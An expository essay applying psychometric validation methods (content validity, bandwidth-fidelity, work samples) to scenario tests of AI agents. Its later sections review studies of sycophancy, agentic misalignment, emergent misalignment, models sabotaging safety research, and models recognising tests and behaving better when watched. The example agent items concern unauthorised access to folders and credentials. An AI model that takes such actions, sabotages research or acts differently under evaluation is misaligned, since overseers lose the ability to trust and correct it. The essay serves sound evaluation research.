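In Hinkin and Tracey's 1999 method, judges rate how well each item fits each definition, for example from 1 to 7, instead of sorting the items. Colquitt and colleagues turn these ratings into two further indices. For correspondence, they divide the average rating on the intended definition by the number of points on the rating scale. For distinctiveness, they subtract each rating on another definition from the rating on the intended one, average the differences, and divide by the number of points minus one. If a measure rated on a 7-point scale averages 5.80 on its own definition and 3.60 and 4.20 on two others, its correspondence is 5.80/7 = 0.83. The differences are 2.20 and 1.60, which average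 1.90, so its distinctiveness is 1.90/6 = 0.32.

To find out what counts as a good value, Colquitt and colleagues applied both methods to 112 scales introduced in four management and applied psychology journals between 2010 and 2016. The judges were 5,150 working adults with no special training. The median substantive-validity coefficient was 0.63. Values depended heavily on the alternatives offered to the judges. A coefficient of 0.70 counts as moderate if the construct correlates weakly with the alternatives and as very strong if it correlates closely with them.

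These cut-offs do not apply to ratings by experts, who may recognise an item from the literature without comparing it with the definition. They also do not apply to tests with a scoring key, for which Colquitt and colleagues think experts are the better judges. The company would therefore need experts to rate its agent tasks, and would have no established norms for their ratings.

Offering judges the outcome itself as an alternative, such as "a tendency to take unauthorised actions", would be a poor test of overlap. Many judges would sort the access items there, which would only confirm an obvious resemblance. Colquitt and colleagues also advise choosing alternatives that are neither causes nor consequences of the construct, and avoiding those that are parts of it. The outcome is a proposed consequence of deference, so it does not meet the first condition.

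All four indices are averages over the items a test contains, so a facet with no items does not lower them. A test consisting of one well-chosen question repeated ten times could get a perfect score. Deleting items can also raise the indices. If the four access and credential items each had a coefficient of 0.55 and the other six 0.85, the average would be 0.73 for the full test and 0.85 without those four items. By the general cut-offs for lay judges, the test's rating would rise from strong to very strong, even though the test had lost two of its five facets.

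Colquitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They call missing content "deficiency" and warn that good values on the four indices are not enough to judge a scale. Of the 56 articles that introduced the 112 scales, 33 reported no content validation, while only one did not report reliability.

As a remedy, they suggest showing experts the definition and the full set of items. The experts would rate how well the set covers the definition and propose items for whatever is missing. This requires a detailed definition. For example, one definition of a good relationship between a leader and a follower is that it is "developmentally mature and effective". Another is that it involves mutual respect, trust and obligation. A judge would need the second definition to notice that no item concerns obligation. The company has the same problem if it defines deference only as a tendency to leave the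 user's decisions to the user. Experts who saw that definition and the six remaining items might find nothing missing. If they also saw the list of five facets, they would almost certainly notice that the items leave out access and credentials.

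## Broad and narrow measures: the bandwidth–fidelity dilemma

A company that wants to cover all five facets of deference in a short test can give each facet only a few items. Cronbach and Gleser described this trade-off in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957). They called the variety of information a test collects its bandwidth, and the certainty of that information its fidelity. When testing time is limited, more bandwidth means less fidelity. Psychologists call this the bandwidth–fidelity dilemma.

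Two other ideas often go by the same name. Salgado (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Bandwidth-Fidelity Dilemma*, describes the dilemma as the claim that broad measures predict broad outcomes moderately well, but the best predictions come from using narrow measures to predict equally narrow outcomes. In debates about hiring, the name is also used for the claim that homogeneous scales, whose items all measure one narrow thing, predict better than mixed ones. Both claims are about what predicts best, whereas the original dilemma is about how to use testing time, so someone could accept the original dilemma and reject both claims.

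### Twenty questions

Judge, Rodell and colleagues (2013), in *Hierarchical Representations of the Five-Factor Model of Personality in Predicting Job Performance*, describe a researcher who has room for 20 questions and can use all 20 on one construct or four on each of its five facets. If two items on the same facet correlate 0.30 and two items on different facets correlate 0.10, 20 items on a single facet have a coefficient alpha of 0.90 but give little information about the other four. Four items on each facet give five scores, each with an alpha of only 0.63.

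According to Cronbach and Gleser, every decision has an ideal compromise between bandwidth and fidelity. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle customers' passwords needs a precise measure of how the agent handles credentials and can ignore the rest for now. If the company is choosing which of several agents to develop further, five rough scores are probably more useful.

Ones and Viswesvaran (1996), in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, treat bandwidth and fidelity as independent. According to Judge and colleagues, the paper argues that a trait's breadth does not prevent a test from measuring it precisely. That is true, but measuring a broad trait precisely takes more items. In the example, a total score from 20 items spread over the five facets has an alpha of 0.75, and reaching 0.90 would take about 55 items.

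The dilemma matters less when long tests are practical. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their agents 286 tasks, more than all but a few job applicants would be willing to complete.

### When consistency lowers prediction

A very noisy test can't predict much, but a test can be fairly precise even when its items don't agree closely with one another. Revelle and Garner, in *Measurement*, give an example from people who took the Eysenck Personality Inventory twice. The nine items in its impulsivity scale had little in common (alpha was only 0.52), yet the scale ranked people fairly consistently, with a correlation of 0.72 between the two occasions.

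A test can even predict less well when its items agree more closely, as in the four tests by Revelle and Garner mentioned earlier, whose items all correlate 0.20 with the criterion. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula for a whole test, adds the limit that each test's correlation with the criterion would approach as similar items were added.

| Mean correlation between items | Alpha with four items | Correlation with the criterion, four items | Limit with any number of items |
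|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

Four items from the least consistent test predict the criterion better than any number of items from the most consistent one. The same pattern appears in real data on household tasks, which Revelle and Garner take from a study of gender roles. Sewing on a button correlates 0.63 with gender, ironing 0.67 and changing fuses −0.65. Sewing and ironing correlate 0.68 with each other, so by the formula their sum would correlate 0.71 with gender, hardly more than ironing alone. Sewing and changing fuses correlate only −0.11, so their sum, with the answers about fuses reversed, would correlate 0.86 with gender, although the pair would make a very inconsistent scale.

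All this assumes that the less consistent items predict the criterion as well as the others do. Revelle and Garner set each item's correlation with the criterion at 0.20 in all four tests. Suppose instead that the items relate to the criterion only through one common attribute, and that they agree less because they are noisier. When the correlation between items drops from 0.40 to 0.10, each item's correlation with the criterion then drops from 0.20 to 0.10, and the four-item test's correlation with the criterion drops from 0.27 to 0.18. The same loss of consistency can therefore improve or damage prediction, depending on whether the items differ in useful content or just in noise.

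Items can also correlate because they share systematic error. *Managing Validity Versus Reliability Trade-Offs in Scale-Building Decisions* attributes conflicts between reliability and validity to this shared error. For example, five items built around the same odd phrase would correlate partly because people react to the phrase, so a test author who keeps the most strongly correlated items would keep those five.

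Choosing items purely for prediction is also risky because some items predict well in one sample by luck. In Revelle and Garner's data from a 50-item survey of gender-related attributes, scores from a regression that weighted each item separately correlated 0.78 with gender in the samples used to find the weights, but only 0.64 among people left out of those samples. Ten items chosen for their individual correlations with gender reached 0.69 in both groups. The sum of all 50 items correlated 0.62 with gender among the people left out, so a good selection improved on the full scale, but by much less than one would expect from the 0.78.

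### The dispute over hiring tests

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five: conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism, openness and extraversion. Each contains several narrower traits. Ones and Viswesvaran argued that employers who want to predict overall job performance should prefer the broad traits, and that the supposed advantages of narrow traits came mainly from statistical artefacts.

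In *Broad sided by broad traits*, published in the same journal issue, Schneider, Hough and Dunnette (1996) agreed that predictors should match criteria in specificity but recommended narrow traits rather than broad ones. Because overall job performance is complex, they proposed identifying the dimensions of performance that matter in a job and matching a specific trait to each. In *Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection*, Paunonen, Rothstein and Jackson (1999) went further and preferred using several homogeneous scales together for every criterion. They claimed that Ones and Viswesvaran's data supported this.

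The two sides were partly making different comparisons. One narrow scale may well predict worse than a broad one. But a set of narrow scales with the best possible weights predicts at least as well as their plain sum in the sample used to find the weights, because equal weights are among the options. The open questions are how large the gain is and whether it holds in new samples.

Judge and colleagues provide the most extensive data, combining 1,176 correlations from 410 samples. Raters first assigned the personality scales in these studies to 30 facets, six for each of the Big Five traits. The criteria were overall job performance, task performance (how well people do the job's core tasks) and contextual performance (mainly helping and cooperating with others). The table shows some of the results.

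| Trait | Criterion | Broad trait | Strongest single facet | Six facets with separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Overall performance | 0.26 | 0.23 (achievement striving) | 0.26 |
| Conscientiousness | Task performance | 0.25 | 0.20 (achievement striving) | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | Contextual performance | 0.32 | 0.29 (achievement striving) | 0.33 |
| Agreeableness | Overall performance | 0.17 | 0.18 (tender-mindedness) | 0.19 |
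| Neuroticism | Contextual performance | −0.16 | −0.24 (angry hostility) | 0.30 |
| Openness | Overall performance | 0.08 | 0.15 (readiness to re-examine values) | 0.30 |
| Extraversion | Overall performance | 0.20 | 0.20 (positive emotions) | 0.41 |

These figures are higher than an employer would observe, because Judge and colleagues corrected them for unreliability in both the personality and performance measures. Without the correction, conscientiousness correlates 0.21 with overall performance instead of 0.26. They also adjusted the last column for the number of facets, which is why its values can fall slightly below those for the broad trait.

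For conscientiousness, Ones and Viswesvaran seem to be right. The broad trait predicts each criterion better than any of its facets does, and weighting the facets separately adds almost nothing. Openness supports the case for narrow measures. Readiness to re-examine values correlates 0.15 with overall performance and a tendency to fantasise correlates −0.14, so adding the two scores together largely cancels their predictive value.

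The 0.41 for extraversion is less convincing. If the six facets were unrelated, their separate correlations with performance would combine to only 0.31. The rest must come from the pattern of correlations among the facets, with some facets correcting for what others measure. Judge and colleagues assembled that pattern from different studies, and some facets appeared in only six of them. Weights based on such a pattern can easily fail in a new group of applicants, as the 50 weights in the gender example partly did.

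### Facets without their shared variance

A facet of conscientiousness may predict job performance only because it measures conscientiousness. To test this, Salgado, Moscoso and Berges (2013), in *Conscientiousness, Its Facets, and the Prediction of Job Performance Ratings*, separated what the facets share from what is specific to each. *The bandwidth dilemma applied to trait emotional intelligence* describes the procedure in three steps. A factor analysis estimates a score for each facet, and a second one estimates the broad trait from those scores. A regression then predicts each facet from the broad trait, and the unpredicted part is the residualised facet.

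In a sample of 226 police officers, conscientiousness correlated 0.25 with overall job performance, 0.28 with task performance and 0.37 with orderliness at work, after corrections for measurement error. The residualised facets of order, industriousness and self-control added nothing to any of these predictions. Salgado, Moscoso, Sanchez and colleagues (2015), in *Validity of the five-factor model and their facets*, applied the method to all of the Big Five and again found that the facets added nothing, for both academic and job performance and for both narrow and broad criteria. The study of emotional intelligence found the same pattern for overall job satisfaction among 228 software engineers.

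Ashton, Paunonen and Lee (2014), in *On the validity of narrow and broad personality traits*, replied with a counterexample in which a narrow scale predicted delinquency better than the broad scale that contained it. The part specific to the narrow trait contributed significantly to the prediction. One such case refutes the idea that facets never add anything, though it doesn't show how often they do.

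The method also makes it harder to detect what a facet adds to prediction. If half of a facet's variance is shared with the broad trait and a fifth is error, removing the shared half raises the proportion of error to two fifths. With 226 people, a correlation below about 0.13 would not be statistically significant, and a facet's specific contribution could well be smaller than that.

Even if the result is right, facet scales can still be useful for prediction, because facet scores include the variance shared with the broad trait. An employer who uses a short scale of industriousness gets the benefit of both the shared variance and the variance specific to the facet. Salgado and colleagues found that the shared part was the predictive one. This matters to a test author deciding which items to delete mainly because it means other items can replace the lost ones.

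### Matching the item to the behaviour

Ajzen and Fishbein studied why people's attitudes often fail to predict what they do. In their account, an attitude and a behaviour each have four elements: an action, its target, a context and a time. Their compatibility principle is that an attitude predicts a behaviour best when the two are equally general or specific in all four. Judge and colleagues quote Ajzen and Fishbein's 1977 statement that correlations without such correspondence are "low and not significant".

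Someone's attitude to protecting the environment, for example, may say little about whether they will take the bus to work next Monday. Asking how they feel about taking the bus to work next Monday should work better. The general attitude is a better match for a general criterion, such as the number of environmentally friendly things the person does in a year.

The deference evaluation illustrates how matching affects the correlations. Suppose the auditors keep five counts, one for each facet, and add them up for an overall count. Each item correlates 0.40 with the count for its own facet and 0.15 with each of the other four. Any two items correlate 0.20, and so do any two counts.

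| Predictor | Count for one facet | Overall count |
|---|---|---|
| The two items on that facet | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| All ten items | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The narrow test predicts the narrow count better than the broad test does, but the broad test is better at predicting the overall count. Whether broad or narrow measures predict best therefore depends on the criterion.

The evidence from hiring supports this only partly. If only breadth mattered, the Big Five should predict overall job performance better than they predict its narrower parts. On average, each of these broad traits explained 3.0% of the variance in overall performance and 2.2% in task performance, as expected, but 4.1% in contextual performance. Among the police officers, too, broad conscientiousness predicted the narrow criterion of orderliness best. The likely reason is that breadth is only part of compatibility, since a narrow trait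 and a narrow criterion can be equally specific but unrelated. Matching worked in the table above because the example assumed that the items and the counts were about the same behaviour.

Matching therefore improves prediction by making the items more like the criterion, which is the resemblance that critics of overlapping items object to. A rule that bans all resemblance would also ban matching. With the overall count as the criterion, the rule would remove all ten items, because each resembles one of the five things the auditors count.

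### Which gains are legitimate?

Not every gain from matching is legitimate, however. In the example, using only the two matching items raises the correlation with a single facet's count from 0.38 to 0.52. Suppose that this gain comes entirely from a shared grader, and that each item correlates 0.15 with every count once an independent team records the behaviour. The two matching items would then predict the count less well than the full test: their correlation with it would be 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the full test.

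Matching a question perfectly to the outcome can also leave nothing to predict. A question about whether an agent opened a particular customer's folder without permission in March specifies the action, target, context and time. If asked in April, it only restates the auditors' record. Asking the agent in February whether it would open that folder without permission in March matches the outcome just as closely, but the answer can turn out to be wrong. Both questions satisfy the compatibility principle equally, so the principle can't be used to distinguish a forecast from a report.

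In the survey data that Revelle and Garner analysed, five broad personality scales predicted attitudes to gun control with a correlation of 0.21, and 27 narrower scales raised this to 0.50. Both figures come from people whose answers had not been used to fit the weights. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from measuring narrower traits, because the 27 scales' 135 items include the two on voting that gave the best forecast. The item on liberal candidates alone correlates 0.57 with the attitude. Some people presumably choose candidates partly for their position on guns, in which case the item records an effect of the attitude it is supposed to predict.

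The same item is also the best single predictor of environmentally friendly behaviour, with a correlation of 0.27, so it measures more than an opinion about guns. None of the best predictors of interest in science resembles the outcome so closely, and there, replacing the five broad scales with the 27 narrow ones raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.36. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ in other ways, but it suggests that much of the large gain for gun control came from two political questions rather than from measuring personality in finer detail.

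## Samples of behaviour and restatements of the outcome

An access item in the deference test resembles its criterion as closely as the voting question resembles attitudes to gun control. But the item records what an agent does before release, while the auditors record what the agent does afterwards. Psychologists who study hiring have long defended items of this kind and have collected a lot of data on how well such items predict.

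### Signs and samples

Wernimont and Campbell argued in 1968 that employers should use tests as samples rather than as signs. A sign indicates a disposition, whereas a sample is an instance of the behaviour the employer wants to predict. A firm hiring a typist could give applicants a conscientiousness questionnaire as a sign of accurate typing, or ask them to type a page as a sample of it.

Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, quotes their complaint about the "unfortunate marriage" between using tests as signs and the classic way of validating them. They proposed a model of behavioural consistency, in which the best predictor of future performance is past performance. An employer would first search an applicant's work history for examples of what the job requires, and use a work sample or simulation if there were none.

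Predicting from a sample requires fewer assumptions than predicting from a sign. The questionnaire helps the firm only if it measures conscientiousness and conscientious people type more accurately. The typing exercise requires only that people who type accurately in the test also do so at work.

Whether an item is a sign or a sample depends on the criterion. One item in the deference test offers the agent a larger purchase than usual and records whether the agent asks first. This item is a sample if the auditors count purchases made without asking, but at most a sign if they count breaches of access.

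Behavioural consistency describes what happens without explaining why. Smith collects several explanations for the success of work samples. A complex task may require abilities that interact, in which case adding up separate ability tests would miss the interaction. People may show their working habits in a realistic task. Applicants who want the job may try harder on a test that looks like it. Or the test may identify people with experience, who are not necessarily the most able. If experience is the explanation, an employer that trains every new employee for six months should expect the test's advantage to shrink.

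### What work-sample tests predict

Work samples owe much of their reputation to two early reviews. In 1974, Asher and Sciarrino classified more than 60 studies. For motor tasks, such as repairing a gearbox, 43% of the correlations with job proficiency exceeded 0.50, and only biographical information did better. Hunter and Hunter's *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (1984) reported a mean of 0.54 for work samples, slightly above the 0.53 for ability tests. In the same year, Schmitt and colleagues published a lower estimate, from a few studies in two journals.

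Roth and colleagues (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, re-examined the earlier literature, added newer studies and got a much lower estimate. The table compares the estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Mean correlation with performance | Corrected for errors in measuring performance? |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter and Hunter | 0.54 | Yes |
| Schmitt and colleagues, 7 correlations with job performance | 0.32 | No |
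| Roth and colleagues, observed | 0.26 | No |
| Roth and colleagues, corrected | 0.33 | Yes |
| Roth and colleagues, 6 contaminated correlations | 0.69 | No |

The fair comparison is between 0.54 and 0.33, because both include the same kind of correction. (By Spearman's formula, a correction from 0.26 to 0.33 implies that the performance measures had a reliability of about 0.62.) Nobody can fully explain the difference, since Hunter and Hunter left no record of the studies they used. But Roth and colleagues found faults in the older material that Asher and Sciarrino reviewed. Some of its "work samples" were written tests of job knowledge. Some studies left out the middle third of the workers and compared only the best with the worst, which exaggerates a correlation. With normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.30 among all workers would rise to about 0.36.

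In the six cases in the last row of the table, the people who judged job performance either knew the work-sample scores or had given the test themselves. The correlation averaged 0.69, compared with 0.26 when different people gave the test and judged performance. There were only six correlations, and some concerned success in training rather than on the job, so the gap of 0.43 is a poor estimate of the usual inflation. It does suggest that contamination can account for more of a correlation than the sampled behaviour does.

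The estimate of 0.33 might still be too low because of range restriction. Employers hire people who seem likely to do well, so test scores vary less among employees than among applicants, which lowers the correlation. Researchers usually correct for this. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that these corrections have often been far too large, and that the estimates for most of the top-ranked selection methods should fall by 0.10 to 0.20.

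Their argument depends on how the employer chose the people in the study. If it hired the top-scoring half of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation of the scores would fall to 0.60 of its original value, and the correction would raise the observed correlation by 67%. But in many studies, the people who take a new test are existing employees hired by some other method. If that method correlates with the new test at 0.50 or less, the standard deviation will seldom fall below 0.90 of its original value, and the correction will usually be less than 10%.

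Roth and colleagues list as a limitation that they lacked the data to correct for range restriction. All but one of their correlations came from workers who had already been hired, not from job applicants. If employers had hired those workers by methods not closely related to the work sample, the correction would raise 0.33 to no more than about 0.36.

Work samples predict job performance, but not outstandingly well, and they partly measure general ability. They correlated 0.32 with cognitive ability tests, and adding a work sample to such a test improved the prediction of job performance by only 0.06.

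The averages also hide large differences between studies. Campion (1972), whose work Smith describes, had maintenance mechanics install pulleys, repair a gearbox, align a motor and fit a bushing. Their results correlated with their supervisors' ratings of tool use, accuracy and mechanical ability, while no written test correlated significantly with those ratings. Inskeep (1971) tested sewing machine operators on three tasks taken almost directly from shirt-making. Their times correlated −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08 with their piece-rate earnings. Smith suspects a problem with earnings as a criterion, but the tasks may instead have left out something important about the job. One used a production machine geared down to run slowly, and none seems to have tested whether an operator could keep up the pace all day.

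Correlations are much higher when the criterion is itself a test. In a 1982 review by Robertson and Kandola, exercises in situational decision-making had a median correlation of 0.28 with the outcomes studied. When the criterion was performance in an assessment centre, where candidates do a series of simulated work tasks, the median rose to 0.75. Robertson and Kandola warned against treating such figures as validity. Agreement between two similar tests shows reliability, but the employer still has to find out whether either test predicts job performance.

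### Conditions for a fair resemblance

These results suggest four conditions under which resemblance between an item and its criterion is legitimate:

1. The item and the criterion are separate occurrences.
2. The people or programs that record the criterion don't know the answers to the item and don't share its errors.
3. The situations in the test represent those in which the criterion arises.
4. The outcome could have differed even if the answer had been the same.

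A test item restates the outcome if both refer to the same event. If the item and the outcome were not recorded independently, some of the correlation between them may be inflation, as in the six contaminated studies.

Unrepresentative situations usually make a correlation too low, so requiring representative ones does little to prevent inflation. The requirement matters because resemblance to the outcome is a reason to keep an item only if it extends to whatever affects the behaviour. An exercise on a slow sewing machine looks like shirt-making, but it may leave out the part of the job that determines what people earn.

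The condition that the outcome could have differed is needed even when the test and the outcome are separate events, because one event can sometimes determine another. For example, someone who fails a driving test is not allowed to drive alone. If they obey the law, they will have no accidents while driving alone, so failing the test would appear to predict safe driving.

The criterion must also represent what the employer cares about. An exercise can resemble an assessment centre in every respect and still have little relation to the job, as Robertson and Kandola pointed out.

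An item that meets all four conditions may still predict nothing, or may predict for a reason unrelated to the construct, as the access items would if they measured an agent's habit of rummaging. The conditions help determine whether a correlation counts as a forecast, but not what the forecast is based on.

### Driving, quitting and stealing

The table applies the conditions to three familiar items, two of them with more than one criterion.

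| Item | Criterion | Separate occurrences? | Independent recording? | Representative situations? | Could the outcome have differed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a driving test | Later accidents | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, for those who pass |
| "I plan to quit" | "I intend to leave this job", in the same survey | No | No | Yes | Hardly |
| "I plan to quit" | A resignation logged within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the log separates resignations from dismissals | Yes |
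| Admitted past theft | A record of the same thefts | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Admitted past theft | Theft detected in the new job | Yes | Only if nobody acts on the answers | Partly | Yes |

The driving test is a behavioural sample, and nobody would suggest removing the driving because it resembles what drivers do later. Its weakness is its narrow range of situations, since the candidate drives carefully for a short time next to an examiner. Many accidents happen to people who are tired, distracted or showing off to friends. According to Smith, a work sample is mainly meant to show what people can do, as opposed to what they know. Accidents also depend on what drivers choose to do when nobody is assessing them.

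Even a good driving test may correlate weakly with accidents, because only people who pass go on to drive. Suppose the scores would correlate −0.20 with accidents if every candidate drove. If only the better half passes, the reduction in the spread of scores that Sackett and colleagues calculate would leave a correlation of about −0.12 among those who pass. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that the test was nearly useless, even though it had kept the worst drivers off the road.

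Whether the item "I plan to quit" restates the outcome can depend on the criterion. If the criterion is another question about leaving in the same survey, both answers report the same intention. People might answer the two questions differently because of carelessness or wording, but hardly because the outcome differed from their forecast. The correlation would show that the two questions measure the same thing reliably.

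If the survey repeated the question six months later, the answers would be separate occurrences, and people could have changed their minds. The first answer would then forecast the second. But the same person would still be reporting both, and someone who dislikes admitting to disloyalty might deny any plan to leave both times, which would raise the correlation.

A resignation logged by the personnel office is a better criterion. An employee who plans to quit may not find another job, may get a pay rise or may put off leaving, and one with no such plan may receive a good offer. An item about plans to quit is therefore a fair predictor of resignation, even though it mentions the act that the office records. Some questionnaires on commitment to an employer contain such items, which has led to a dispute over what those questionnaires predict. The record would no longer be independent of the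 answers if managers read them and pushed employees who planned to quit into resigning.

Some integrity tests, which employers use to identify applicants who may be dishonest, ask directly about past theft. The answer restates the outcome if the criterion is a record of the same thefts, such as one kept by a previous employer, but forecasts it if the criterion is theft in the new job. However, an admission requires both having stolen and being willing to say so. If the criterion is theft that employees later admit in a survey, frank people will report more on both occasions, and the correlation will partly reflect their frankness.

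Using detected theft as the outcome avoids this problem, but companies miss most of the theft they don't look for. An invented example shows how much detection matters. A company hires 1,000 people, of whom 100 admit to past theft. During the first year, 30 of these 100 and 90 of the other 900 steal something.

| How the company detects theft | Detected among the 100 who admitted past theft | Detected among the other 900 | Correlation between admission and detected theft |
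|---|---|---|---|
| It catches every thief | 30 | 90 | 0.18 |
| It catches one thief in ten in both groups | 3 | 9 | 0.06 |
| It catches one in five of those who admitted theft and one in ten of the others | 6 | 9 | 0.12 |

When detection is poor but equal in both groups, the correlation drops from 0.18 to 0.06. If security staff know who admitted to theft and watch those people more closely, this inflates the correlation to 0.12, even though the amount people steal has not changed. The inflated figure is closer to the true value of 0.18 because the two errors partly cancel. A plausible correlation therefore does not show that a company's records are independent.

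### Good forecasts that explain nothing

The item "I plan to quit" may predict resignations better than any other item in a survey, but a manager will learn very little from it about why people are leaving. Planning to quit is a late step towards resigning, and the manager needs to know about the earlier ones.

Including such an item can even hide the explanation. Suppose unfair treatment by a supervisor affects resignations only by making people plan to quit. If unfair treatment correlates 0.50 with the plan, and the plan correlates 0.40 with resigning, unfair treatment will correlate 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 with resigning. A regression that includes both predictors will give unfair treatment a weight of zero, because it adds nothing to the prediction once the plan is known. A company would be wrong to conclude that supervisors don't matter, because replacing the unfair supervisor would lead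 fewer people to plan to quit, and so fewer to resign.

The company can use the item without this problem if it only wants to know how many replacements to recruit. If it wants to reduce resignations, it should leave the plan out of the regression or treat it as an intermediate step.

Admitted theft has a similar limit. Past theft may predict future theft because a person is short of money, has few scruples or has always worked where stealing was easy, and each would call for a different response. An employer that only wants to avoid hiring thieves doesn't need to know the reason, but an AI developer usually does, because it can retrain its agent. An agent that opens a forbidden folder may have overlooked the limit, searched too widely or understood the limit and ignored it. The same failed item could predict the same breach in all three cases, but the developer would need to know which one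 applied before it could fix the agent.

### Predicting behaviour in new scenarios

Scenario tests of AI agents are behavioural samples, because researchers place a model in a simulated situation and record what it does. The access items in the deference test are an example. They clearly meet the conditions that the occurrences are separate and that the outcome could have differed. It is usually less clear whether somebody records the outcome independently and whether the scenarios represent real use. One way to investigate is to check whether behaviour in some scenarios predicts behaviour in others.

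In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used twelve model configurations and nine evaluations, each with several conditions. In the one on sycophancy, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. They then generated new scenarios from a description of each condition, recorded what the model did in them, and checked whether it misbehaved most in the conditions where the original evaluation had found the most misbehaviour.

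The correlation from the new scenarios averaged only 0.14, compared with 0.04 from asking the models how they would behave and 0.53 from averaging the measured behaviour of other models. The exception was an evaluation of agentic misalignment, in which an agent may act against the organisation that uses it. On that evaluation, the new scenarios gave a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.30 for the average of other models. On the other eight evaluations, the correlations from the new scenarios ranged from −0.15 to 0.29.

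The new scenarios were separate occurrences, and the models could have behaved differently in them. They apparently failed to represent the original situations, even though they came from descriptions of those situations. Showing the actual test questions to the scenario generator didn't help either, since the average correlation was then 0.11. Measuring the model again on the original questions predicted much better, but that comes close to a check of reliability. For the company with the deference test, the practical lesson is that a scenario about a forbidden folder may say little about other forbidden folders, however similar they look to the person who wrote it. (The evidence is indirect, because Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within each model, while the company wants to compare agents.)

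*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition for agents that do industrial maintenance tasks. Teams could see their scores on a public leaderboard, and the organisers later scored them in a hidden evaluation. The correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 among 13 teams in the execution track. With so few teams, the execution figure is compatible with any correlation from −0.64 to 0.45, so it does not show that the public ranking was worthless. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores, and these ties make it hard to tell how well their ranking carries over to the hidden evaluation.

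Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents by how well their results carry over to new scenarios, and they describe tests of increasing difficulty. The easiest uses a random selection of scenarios that developers haven't seen. They consider failing this test damning, but think passing it shows little. A harder test holds out a whole type of equipment, for example by ranking agents on chillers and then checking the ranking on pumps. In PHMForge, another benchmark they cite, the success rate was 84.1% on bearing problems and 42.7% on motor problems. Such a drop need not damage prediction, because the ranking would stay the same if all agents did equally worse on motors. But a customer who expected 84% would still be misled.

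Patel and colleagues call agreement between the two rankings predictive validity, which is a narrower use of the term than usual. Both rankings come from tests, and the researchers acknowledge having no data on outcomes in use, such as how often human operators override an agent. Robertson and Kandola's warning about tests that predict other tests therefore applies to the 0.69 as well.

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about propensities (tendencies such as risk aversion) helps to predict performance on unfamiliar benchmarks. For 12 models, they trained programs to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, using ratings of the abilities each question required. They then added ratings of the propensities each question called on. They evaluated the programs by AUROC, the probability that a program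 gives a higher score to a correctly answered question than to a wrongly answered one, where 0.5 is guessing. On benchmarks not used to train the programs, the extra ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015 and not statistically significant.

The benchmarks left out of training provide separate occurrences, and the small gain on them is unlikely to be due to chance. But these were language and reasoning questions rather than tasks for agents, so the result gives no evidence on whether scenarios represent an agent's work.

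### Prompt formats reserved for evaluation

An agent may also score well on a test because the format is familiar. If its developer trained it on requests that look like those in the test, it may behave well only on such requests. Developers can guard against this by reserving some prompt formats for evaluation.

The most demanding test that Patel and colleagues propose is to reword a request, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant context. An agent that can do the task should do equally well after these changes. They have not yet run this test, but PHMForge offers some evidence. The success rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when its requests were vague, as a busy operator's might be. Reserved formats make a test more representative only if users write in a similar way, and a format that no customer would use just makes the test harder.

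A model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave their models seven versions of a system prompt, from one that strongly encouraged a tendency to one that strongly discouraged it. For most models and tendencies, the measured level followed the prompt closely, with correlations of 0.90 or more. A company that tests its agent under its own system prompt therefore can't assume that the results will hold when customers write their own.

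Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, excluded test items by subject matter rather than format. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. Their benchmark has 3,202 items on eight kinds of misbehaviour. For each trained model, they removed the items from its training domain. For example, a model trained to write insecure code was not tested on requests for malware.

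Misbehaviour in the domain of the training is by definition not emergent, so items that elicit it are irrelevant and can be deleted. The deference test is different, because staying within access limits is part of deference. Deleting the in-domain misbehaviour items still reduced coverage. Domingues and colleagues dropped a kind of misbehaviour for a training set if fewer than 100 items on it remained, because the estimate would have been too noisy. Removing the shared domain separates the test items more clearly from the training, but it doesn't show that they represent what users will ask.

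### Real tasks as a check on realism

A scenario can fail to represent real use because the model detects that it is a test. The model may then behave better than usual, like the learner sitting next to an examiner. *Pressure Reveals Character* usefully had human raters check whether its scenarios were realistic, but a model may detect signs of a test that people miss.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used the models themselves as judges. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's tool calls. They found that Petri's scenarios were often unrealistic, so they rebuilt the environment to imitate Claude Code, a program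 for writing software with an AI agent.

To check the result, they took records of the institute's own work with Claude Code, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran those tasks again in the simulated environment. The tested models then saw pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the one from an evaluation. Most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

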